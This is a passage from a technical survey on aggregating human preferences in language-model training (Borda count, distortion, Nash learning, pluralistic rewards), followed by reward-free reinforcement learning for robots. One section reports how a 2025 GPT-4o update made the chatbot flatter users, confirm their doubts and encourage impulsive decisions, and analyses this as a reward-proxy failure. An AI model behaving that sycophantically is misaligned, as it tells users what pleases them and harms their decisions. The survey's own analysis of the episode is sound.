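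$$\Pr[a \succ b] = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers choose the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser})\big).$$

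The reward model takes the prompt and the answer as input, but not the identity of the person who chose between answers. An answer to a given prompt therefore gets the same score whoever asked for it.

In the last step, developers train the policy to earn a high reward while staying near the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

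The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the original one, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises that movement. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the two are equivalent in their analysis, so "standard training" here means either.

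As Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recall, the best policy for this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose 60% of people prefer a short summary and 40% a long one, and the original model writes each kind half the time. The fitted rewards differ by $\log(60/40) \approx 0.41$. With $\lambda = 1$, the trained model writes short summaries 60% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it writes them 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer long summaries almost never get one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls this amplification of majority views preference collapse.

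### How one reward settles disagreements

With more than two possible answers, the majority doesn't always get its way either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if developers compare all pairs of answers equally often and have unlimited data, the fitted rewards rank answers by their Borda count. This is the average probability that an answer beats another one, over all $m$ answers:

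$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac1m \sum_{b} \Pr[a \succ b],$$

where an answer counts as beating itself half the time. A short calculation explains the result. At the best fit, the wins that the rewards predict for each answer must add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_b \Pr[a \succ b].$$

The left side increases with an answer's reward, so the answer with the most wins also has the highest reward.

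Borda count is an old voting rule with well-known oddities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If everyone judges every pair, the wins are as follows.

| | Against red | Against green | Against blue | Total |
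|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red wins, even though three of the five people rank blue first. Without green, blue would beat red by three to two, so the outcome depends on an option that nobody ranks first.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population. After standard training, the model named red as its favourite colour with a probability close to one. When they removed green from the data, it named blue. The experiment confirms that the effect occurs in actual training, although its single prompt with three one-word answers is much simpler than what a real chatbot handles.

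Red may still be the right answer, because it is nobody's last choice and blue is the last choice of two people. Red is the better compromise if the three blue supporters like it almost as much as blue, but blue may be better if they dislike red. The rankings don't show how much they like red.

People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three blue supporters claimed to like red least, red would drop to 4 wins, green would rise to 5, and blue would win with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the people who rate a chatbot's answers have the same incentive.

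The choice of pairs also affects the ranking. When some answers appear in comparisons more often than others, each answer's score depends mostly on how it does against the common ones. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of user values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average value. Standard training ranks it first if the third answer makes up 2% of the answers that developers sample for comparison and the other two have equal shares. If the third answer makes up 4%, standard training ranks the first answer first. More data would not help, because the scores are already exact.

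To see how common this is, the same researchers estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option came up for comparison could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. These figures show that real opinions can produce the problem, but they don't measure how often chatbots have it, because the rewards come from survey responses and an assumed model of choice.

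The Borda result has a qualification. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites work by Xiao and colleagues showing that standard training does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair.

### When some people care more

Suppose 60% of users value answers $a$ and $b$ at 0.5 and 0.2, and the other 40% value them at 0 and 0.9. Answer $b$ has the higher average utility, $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.48$, against 0.30 for $a$. Suppose also that a person with utilities $u$ prefers $a$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(a) - u(b)))$, where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. With $\beta = 10$, members of the majority choose $a$ 95% of the time and members of the minority almost never do, so $a$ wins

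$$0.6 \times \sigma(3) + 0.4 \times \sigma(-9) \approx 57\%$$

of comparisons. The reward model scores $a$ higher, and the trained chatbot gives the answer with the lower average utility.

The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ causes this loss. With a gap of 0.3, a person already chooses the answer they prefer 95% of the time, so a gap of 0.9 can add at most five percentage points. If people chose less consistently, their choices would reveal more about the size of the gap. With $\beta = 1$, the majority would choose $a$ 57% of the time and the minority 29%. Answer $a$ would then win only 46% of comparisons, and the reward model would correctly score $b$ higher.

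Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Standard training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a few seconds of reading, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

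Underweighting strong preferences can also be a safeguard. A developer who fully counted the intensity of preferences would give great influence to the users with the most extreme ones, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving those users could be quite dangerous. In the grant example, the strong preference reflects a real need, but a reward model cannot distinguish such a need from an obsession.

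A better method of fitting can't solve the problem in general, because the comparisons may not contain the necessary information. If people always chose what they valued more, $a$ would win 60% of comparisons whether the minority valued $b$ at 0.9 or at 0.1. At 0.1, $b$'s average utility would be only 0.16, and $a$ would be the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous comparisons of this kind is always enough to reveal which answer has the higher average utility. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people who choose with some randomness.

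### How large the loss can be

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method delivers, in the worst case over all populations:

$$\mathrm{dist}(f) = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_\pi U(\pi)}{U(\pi_f)}.$$

Here $U$ is average utility, with each person's utilities between 0 and 1, and $\pi_f$ is the policy that method $f$ produces from unlimited comparisons. The maximum is over all policies that stay close enough to the original model. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the example with two answers, always giving $a$ has a ratio of $0.48/0.30 = 1.6$.

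If each user gives a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\kappa = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. The proof constructs a population whose comparisons look like coin tosses. With $\beta = 10$, suppose 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The special answer's average utility is about 0.048, five times that of any other answer. But the few enthusiasts, who nearly always choose it, exactly offset the many people who lean slightly against it, so it wins half of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly. Nothing in the data distinguishes the special answer, and a method can only pick it by luck.

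The loss in this example is less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a large ratio need not mean a large loss. Several comparisons from each user could also help, because they could show that a few people choose the same answer every time. Gölz and colleagues show that standard training can't use this information. Their lower bound still holds for any method that gives little probability to an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote, and most reasonable voting rules satisfy this condition.

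One method achieves the lower bound exactly. Nash learning from human feedback doesn't fit a reward to each answer. It estimates how often each answer beats each other one, then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi_{\text{Nash}} = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \Pr[\,y \succ y'\,], \qquad y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi',$$

where both policies must stay near the original model. This is a symmetric game, so the solution wins at least half the time against any permitted opponent, including the policy $\pi^\star$ with the highest average utility.

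The guarantee follows from replacing the S-shaped curve with straight lines. Its slope is steepest in the middle, at $1/4$, and its average slope from 0 to $\beta$ is $s = (\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12)/\beta$. For any two answers, these slopes give

$$\Pr[y \succ y'] - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\big(\tfrac14\, U(y) - s\, U(y')\big).$$

Averaging over answers from $\pi_{\text{Nash}}$ and $\pi^\star$ makes the left side at least zero, so $\tfrac14 U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) \ge s\,U(\pi^\star)$. Therefore $U(\pi^\star)/U(\pi_{\text{Nash}})$ is at most $1/(4s) = \kappa$. Gölz and colleagues suggest $\beta \approx 4.6$ as a plausible value, at which a person picks the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. Nash learning then has a distortion of about 2.34, so it achieves at least 43% of the best achievable average utility.

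Standard training has weaker guarantees, as the table shows for large $\beta$.

| | Free to move away from the original model | Must stay near the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Between about $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ | At least exponential in $\beta$ |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |

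The exponential figure arises because the constraint can rule out the answer that most comparisons involved. For example, with $\beta = 10$ and three answers, suppose nearly everyone values $a$ at 0.1, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1, but 0.02% of users value $b$ at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all comparisons are between $c$ and either $a$ or $b$. Both nearly always lose to $c$, but the minority's support lets $b$ win 0.025% of the time and $a$ only 0.022%, so $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$. This does no harm if the chatbot can give $c$, which has the highest reward. But if the original model almost never gives $c$, the constraint keeps that answer rare, and standard training leads the chatbot to give $b$ rather than $a$, even though the average utility of $b$ is 0.0002 and that of $a$ is 500 times higher.

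This example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model gives. Developers often take the compared answers from the original model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of standard training is in that case. They also show that if developers choose the two answers in a pair jointly, instead of drawing each independently, the distortion of standard training can be arbitrarily large.

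The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Its top-ranked model may be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. The ranking also depends on which models are compared with each other, so Gölz and colleagues are concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Other ways to combine preferences

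A developer unhappy with Borda count can choose another rule. The next table applies several rules to the 60% majority and 40% minority from the example with $a$ and $b$, assuming the developer knows everyone's utilities where a rule requires them and doesn't restrict how the policy can change.

| Rule | Share of answers that are $b$ | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
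| Standard training or maximal lottery | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Highest average reward | 100% | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Highest worst-group reward | 42% | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Two rewards, drawn at random | 40% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Two rewards, each user chooses | 40% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

When the policy can move freely, the solution of the Nash learning game is a maximal lottery. If some answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always gives that answer. In the colour example it always gives blue, whether or not green is an option, so the two people who like blue least get it every time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that a version of Gemma trained by a related method did the same.

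Lotteries are random only when no answer beats all the others. Suppose Ana prefers red to blue to green, Bob green to red to blue, and Carla blue to green to red. Red then beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. Dong and colleagues use a cycle like this to show that no single reward can fit the votes. A two-to-one win requires a reward difference of $\log 2$, so the three differences would have to add up to $3\log 2$, but differences around a cycle add up to zero. A more detailed reward model may even make the problem worse, because distinguishing more answers gives it more cycles to fit.

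Standard training on this population made Gemma name the same arbitrary colour every time, which was green in that run. Lottery-based training made it name each colour about a third of the time. That is fairer over many conversations, but Carla still gets her favourite only by chance. The method's main practical drawback is that developers must estimate how often any answer beats any other in each context, and solve a game instead of maximising a score.

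Maximising the average reward requires knowing something about who made each comparison. Shirali and colleagues show what different amounts of information allow. If the data contain pairs of choices by the same person, developers can estimate how much people disagree and partly correct DPO for it. If every type of user judges every pair, an exact method exists, which uses only the unanimous verdicts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of a unanimous vote for $a$ against one for $b$ are

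$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u},$$

where $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s reward for $a$ minus its reward for $b$. The sum of the differences is what the average requires.

A panel of three people from the table's majority and two from its minority, still with $\beta = 10$, gives a sum of $3 \times 3 - 2 \times 9 = -9$, so unanimous votes favour $b$ by about 8,100 to one. But the panel agrees only once in about 9,400 comparisons, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss that trains the policy directly and is guaranteed to find the best policy cannot use the comparisons on which people disagree.

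They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B for three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium texts respectively. Training on unanimous labels raised the policy's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. A less wasteful method is to fit a reward model for each type, average their scores and use the average to relabel the data, but this requires training and storing several models. The average can still serve some people poorly, as it does the majority in the table.

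Worst-group reward, also known as MaxMin-RLHF, protects whichever group does worst. It fits a reward $r_g$ to each group's comparisons and trains the policy to maximise the lowest:

$$\max_\pi \min_g \; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(y)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}.$$

In the table this gives both groups 0.375, which is below the average of 0.48 that $b$ alone would give. As with worst-case training for prediction, developers need group labels and enough data from each group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, trained a model to write film reviews for a majority that liked positive reviews and a minority that liked concise ones. The method came close to parity only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the data. Their alternative learns the features of a good answer from everyone's comparisons, then uses each group's comparisons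 only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. It won up to 20% more often in their tests.

A deeper objection is that comparisons don't determine which group is worst off. Adding 1 to all of the minority's rewards doesn't change the differences between them, so the comparisons would be the same. But the majority would then have the lower reward under every policy, so the rule would always give $a$. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this kind of dependence on added constants. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore has to justify a common scale for the groups' rewards from outside the data.

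Other rules lie between the average and the minimum. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tests a rule that gives more weight to groups whose past scores were low and switches to a plain average when the scores are nearly equal. The study treats countries as groups and uses survey questions about politics and society. The rule reached a fairness index of about 0.99 out of 1 with two of the reward measures, but a model without any preference training already scored between 0.83 and 0.98. The index also measures only whether groups score equally, so equally bad answers would score 1 too. Because the rule weights whole countries, it doesn't help someone who disagrees with most of their compatriots.

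All these rules produce one policy for everyone. Halpern and colleagues instead learn several reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$, with weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to one, and train a chatbot for each. They require pairwise calibration, which means that for every two answers, the weight of the rewards that favour $a$ matches the share of people who do:

$$\sum_{j=1}^k \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}[r_j(a) > r_j(b)] \approx \Pr[\text{a random person prefers } a \text{ to } b].$$

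A small set of rewards can be enough. If we knew the full preferences of $k$ random people, the share of them who prefer $a$ would estimate the population's share with a mean squared error of at most $1/(4k)$. For 25 people, that is at most 0.01, or a typical gap of ten percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set from the population's shares is computationally hard. Halpern and colleagues build theirs step by step, fitting each new reward to the remaining error. In their experiments, these sets matched people's choices better than the best possible single reward.

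The rewards in a calibrated set needn't belong to any real group of people. If people rank three colours and every pair of colours splits the population evenly, half may hold one ranking and half its reverse, but three different pairs of opposite rankings fit the comparisons equally well. So none of the resulting chatbots may have the combination of tastes a user wants. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove rewards that differ sharply from most people's without losing much calibration, but removing them deliberately leaves out some users.

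Developers can use the finished set in several ways. Showing everyone several answers takes more computing and more reading. Drawing one chatbot at random keeps the variety of answers across the population but helps each user little, as the table shows. Letting users choose gives the highest average, 0.66, more than any single policy can achieve, provided that users know and state what they want. Developers could instead fit a reward to each individual, but Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set, partly because extreme personalisation can create echo chambers and deepen polarisation.

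### Two changes to ChatGPT

Many users disliked two changes OpenAI made to the model behind ChatGPT in 2025, for largely different reasons. The first was an update to GPT-4o, which reached all users by 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

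According to the company's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. The candid answer has the higher weighted total only if the thumbs signal has less than 37.5% of the weight, so a small change in weight near that point can make training favour flattery.

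OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

This episode mainly shows that users' ratings were a poor proxy for what they want. The ratings recorded whether people liked an answer at that moment, but someone may enjoy being agreed with and be worse off for it later. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. No voting rule would have corrected this. If most people in every group give the flattering answer a thumbs-up, it wins under Borda count, a maximal lottery and worst-group reward. It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings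 contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test of each change alone.

In its first account, OpenAI also wrote that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference", and announced that people would be able to choose from several default personalities. That would help users who differ in taste, but someone who chose a flattering personality could still come to regret it.

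Disagreement played a larger part in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of complaint. Some people had built their work around a particular model, and its removal disrupted their routines. Others missed GPT-4o's personality, and one wrote that it had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within three days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return and called its sudden removal a mistake.

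OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* attributes the reversal to some of its paying subscribers, who needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and style of conversation. Even users with identical tastes would have needed time to switch, but the preference for warmth is a real difference between users, since others didn't share it. The complaints came from people who chose to speak up, so they don't show how many users felt the same.

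These preferences are also hard to separate from the problem in April. People missed the warmth of the same model whose update had flattered them too much, and a wish for a warm tone can become a wish for agreement. A developer could learn more by asking the same users again after some weeks. Lasting differences between users would suggest that they want different things, whereas regret over answers they had once rated highly would suggest that the ratings were a poor proxy.

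OpenAI responded by offering more choice. Its *GPT‑5.1*, published on 12 November 2025, announced a warmer default model and easier customisation. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs". Users could now choose styles such as professional, candid or quirky. VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5* reports that two existing options were renamed, "listener" to "friendly" and "robot" to "efficient", and that the model has the same capabilities under every option.

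The options therefore let users settle disagreements about tone, but not about what the model can do. *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, a critical review, calls the result "one size with an adjustable personality" and argues that the real difference is between the faster and the more powerful versions of the model. It also warns that customisation can create feedback loops.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. In a comparison test among all users, a group this small can change the result by at most a tenth of a percentage point, however strongly its members feel. Some of them objected to the newer GPT-5.2 partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to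 detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o, so the company had chosen not to provide part of what they wanted.

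## Agents trained before the reward is known

A chatbot's developers have to infer a reward from people's comparisons of answers, but a robot's user can often write one down as a formula, such as the height of the robot's wrist. The difficulty is that the user usually writes the formula after training has finished.

An agent trained for one reward is of little use to a user with a different one. Most agents learn a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A reward received $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Suppose a robot moves between three rooms and earns 1 for each step in the first. One action leads to discounted visit counts of 6, 3 and 1 for the three rooms, and another leads to counts of 6, 1 and 3. Both actions have a Q-value of 6, so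 a user who cares about the third room can't tell from the Q-values that the second action is better. The training data may not help either, since the robot earns nothing in the third room and may rarely visit it.

### Where each way of behaving leads

The agent can learn where a policy leads without knowing any reward. The successor measure gives the expected discounted number of future visits to each state $s'$:

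$$M^\pi(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s, a, \pi).$$

A policy's value for any reward $r$ is then a weighted sum of these visits:

$$Q_r^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s').$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the visits add up to 10. Policy A has visits (6, 3, 1) and policy B has (1, 3, 6).

| Reward per step in each room | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
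| (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 6 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 8 | 13 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |

Changing the reward changes which policy is better, and identifying the better one takes three multiplications and no new training. Similarly, a stored probability lets users with different losses choose different actions. But in the last row, both policies are worth 3 to a user who wants the middle room, although a robot that stayed there would earn up to 10. The agent can easily evaluate old policies on a new reward, but it also needs one of them to be good for that reward.

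### The data needed to prepare for every reward

An agent can predict where its policies lead only if its data cover the places it can reach. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) splits the problem into two phases. The agent first collects data without being given a reward. It then receives a reward and has to find a nearly optimal policy for it from the data alone. To collect the data, the algorithm creates its own reward for reaching one particular state, trains the agent to get there, and then does the same for the next state.

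With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per attempt, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy for a known reward takes on the order of $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. Jin and colleagues prove that preparing for every reward takes $S$ times as many.

To see where the extra factor comes from, suppose a button sends the agent to one of 1,000 rooms, all equally likely. If the reward is known and lies between 0 and 1, the agent needs only the average reward after a press, which it can estimate to within about 0.05 from 100 presses. To prepare for every reward, it needs the probability of each room, and 100 presses reach at most 100 of them. If a later user wants exactly those rooms, the agent would conclude from its data that the button always works, although it works at most a tenth of the time.

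Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs up to $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, and later algorithms reduced this to $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, according to *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints* (2024). For attempts of 100 steps, that is a 10,000-fold reduction, ignoring constants and logarithms. The factor $S^2$ remains, and it shrinks only if the agent has to prepare for fewer rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a bound of $H^3SA\log N/\varepsilon^2$ when only $N$ rewards come up at the planning stage. Here $\log N$ replaces one factor of $S$, so with 1,000 states and 1,000 rewards, a factor of 1,000 falls to about 7.

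These bounds assume a limited number of distinct states. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so it never returns to exactly the same state and can't keep a table of visits.

### Successor features

One solution is to describe each state by a few features $\varphi(s)$, such as forward speed and wrist height, and to predict the discounted total of each feature instead of visits to each state:

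$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\varphi(s_{t+1}) \;\Big|\; s,a,\pi\Big].$$

If a reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s) = w^\top\varphi(s)$, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of the features' expected discounted future totals, $w^\top\psi^\pi(s,a)$. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues developed this method in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) from Peter Dayan's earlier successor representation, which covered only discrete states.

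They combined it with a way to get more out of stored policies. For a new reward, the agent computes the value of each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) gives the guarantee that, from any state, the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored one. It can do better because the agent can switch policies partway.

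Later methods replace the list of policies with a continuous family. Each vector $z$ defines a reward $\varphi(s)^\top z$. A single network learns the successor features $\psi(s,a,z)$ of a policy $\pi_z$ meant to be optimal for that reward. When a user supplies a reward, linear regression finds the $z$ whose reward matches it best on a sample of states.

The features must still be chosen. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) tested many ways of learning them and found that only Laplacian eigenfunctions worked reliably. These are patterns that vary slowly as the agent moves around. Even sensible features, such as the state's $x$ and $y$ coordinates, could fail. A method that doesn't choose the features separately performed best overall.

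### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train two networks together. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ describes where the agent will go if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi_z$. The backward network $B(s')$ describes how the agent can reach state $s'$. Both output $d$ numbers, and the product of the two outputs estimates the successor measure:

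$$M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z,$$

where $\rho(s')$ is the share of $s'$ in the training data.

The training equation relies on a simple relation between consecutive steps. The discounted visits expected from now on consist of the next state plus $\gamma$ times the visits expected from there. Write $m_z(s,a,s')$ for the product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$. For a recorded step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and a random state $s'$ from the data, training minimises

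$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(m_z(s_t,a_t,s') - \gamma\,\bar m_z(s_{t+1},a',s')\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[m_z(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi_z$ chooses in $s_{t+1}$. The squared term makes the visits predicted now consistent with those predicted one step later. The last term raises the prediction for the state that the agent actually reached. The bar marks a product computed from copies of the networks, which training holds fixed while it adjusts the originals. No reward appears anywhere in the equation.

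Substituting the estimate of $M$ into the formula for a policy's value shows how a reward becomes a vector:

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\,r(s)B(s)\,].$$

The user labels a sample of states with rewards, multiplies each reward by that state's backward vector $B$, and averages the results to get $z_r$. Suppose four states have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 and backward vectors (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The average is $z_r = (0.5, 0.5)$. If the forward network gives (3, 1) for turning left and (1, 4) for turning right, their dot products with $z_r$ are 2 and 2.5, so the agent turns right. To send the agent to a particular state, the user can skip the labels and set $z$ to that state's $B$.

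Touati and Ollivier prove that if the two conditions hold exactly for every $z$, then $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for any reward. In general this requires $z$ to have as many components as there are states. With three rooms, $F$ could store the discounted visits and $z_r$ would list the three rewards. A robot has far too many states for that, so its networks use tens or hundreds of components and only approximate the successor measure.

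Training is also circular, because $F$ describes policies that the agent chooses by using $F$. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a one-step version that avoids this. Its networks take the next action from the data, so they learn where the recorded behaviour leads, and the method then uses them to derive a policy for each $z$. The targets stay fixed during training, but each policy is only one step of improvement away from the recorded behaviour.

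### A humanoid robot

Researchers call such agents behavioural foundation models. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained one for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. It learned in simulation, using 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long. The simulator varied the masses of the robot's parts, the friction and other physical properties so that the policy wouldn't depend on one exact set of values.

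The training did include some rewards. One extra term favoured movements that resembled the human recordings, and another penalised actions that could damage the robot, such as pushing a joint to its limit. Every later user gets these preferences, whether or not they want the robot to move like a person.

Li and colleagues measured how much performance this model lost by being prepared for the real world. They compared it with an idealised model that could observe the full state of the simulation and faced no variation in the physics. The deployable model was 2.5% worse at following movements, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse at maximising rewards. They suggest that rewards were hard to maximise because most states earned no reward, and because estimating $z$ from a small sample is unreliable when the physics varies. A few trials with a reward for standing still went very badly,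 and each estimate of $z$ used a different random sample of states.

One model made the real robot follow dances and sports movements, reach poses, and walk, crouch or raise its arms when given rewards for doing so. Because $z_r$ is an average of rewards times vectors, adding two rewards adds their $z_r$ vectors. This let the robot walk backwards with its arms raised, a combination it hadn't trained on. It also got up after people dragged it to the ground. These tests were mostly qualitative and covered a few selected tasks, so they show that the method can work on hardware but not how often it fails.

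When a policy isn't good enough, the user can search for a better $z$ without changing the networks. Li and colleagues attached 4 kilograms to the robot's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the original $z$, the robot hit something within 5 seconds. They then searched by trying many vectors, keeping the best and trying more near those, and the robot balanced for over 15 seconds. A similar search reduced the tracking error by about 29% for a leap on a surface with different friction.

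### Better policies than the formula finds

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) tested such searches on 64 simulated tasks with four pretrained models. Their LoLA method draws several vectors near the current $z$, runs the agent with each for 100 or 250 steps from the same starting state, and moves $z$ towards those that produced more reward. Within 20 episodes, rewards rose by about 10% for four simpler bodies and 40% for a humanoid.

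The models therefore already contained better policies than the ones $z_r$ selected. Fine-tuning all of a policy's parameters lowered performance at first, and on the humanoid it destroyed the existing skills within a few steps. The search adjusts hundreds of numbers in $z$ rather than the millions in the network. LoLA's main drawback is that it must repeatedly return the environment to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a physical robot.

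Sikchi and colleagues also looked for the source of the shortfall by running two long searches, one with the true reward and one with the reward reconstructed from the model's features. Even the search with the reconstructed reward could improve on $z_r$ when it used the original data, so training had not made every $\pi_z$ optimal for its own reward. The search with the true reward gave consistently better results, so the reconstruction had also lost some information about the reward.

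Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, trace part of the training problem to the choice of practice rewards. Most methods draw $z$ evenly from all directions, but a body can vary its behaviour in only a few of them. The variance in value between policies, averaged over such random rewards, is

$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\lambda_i,$$

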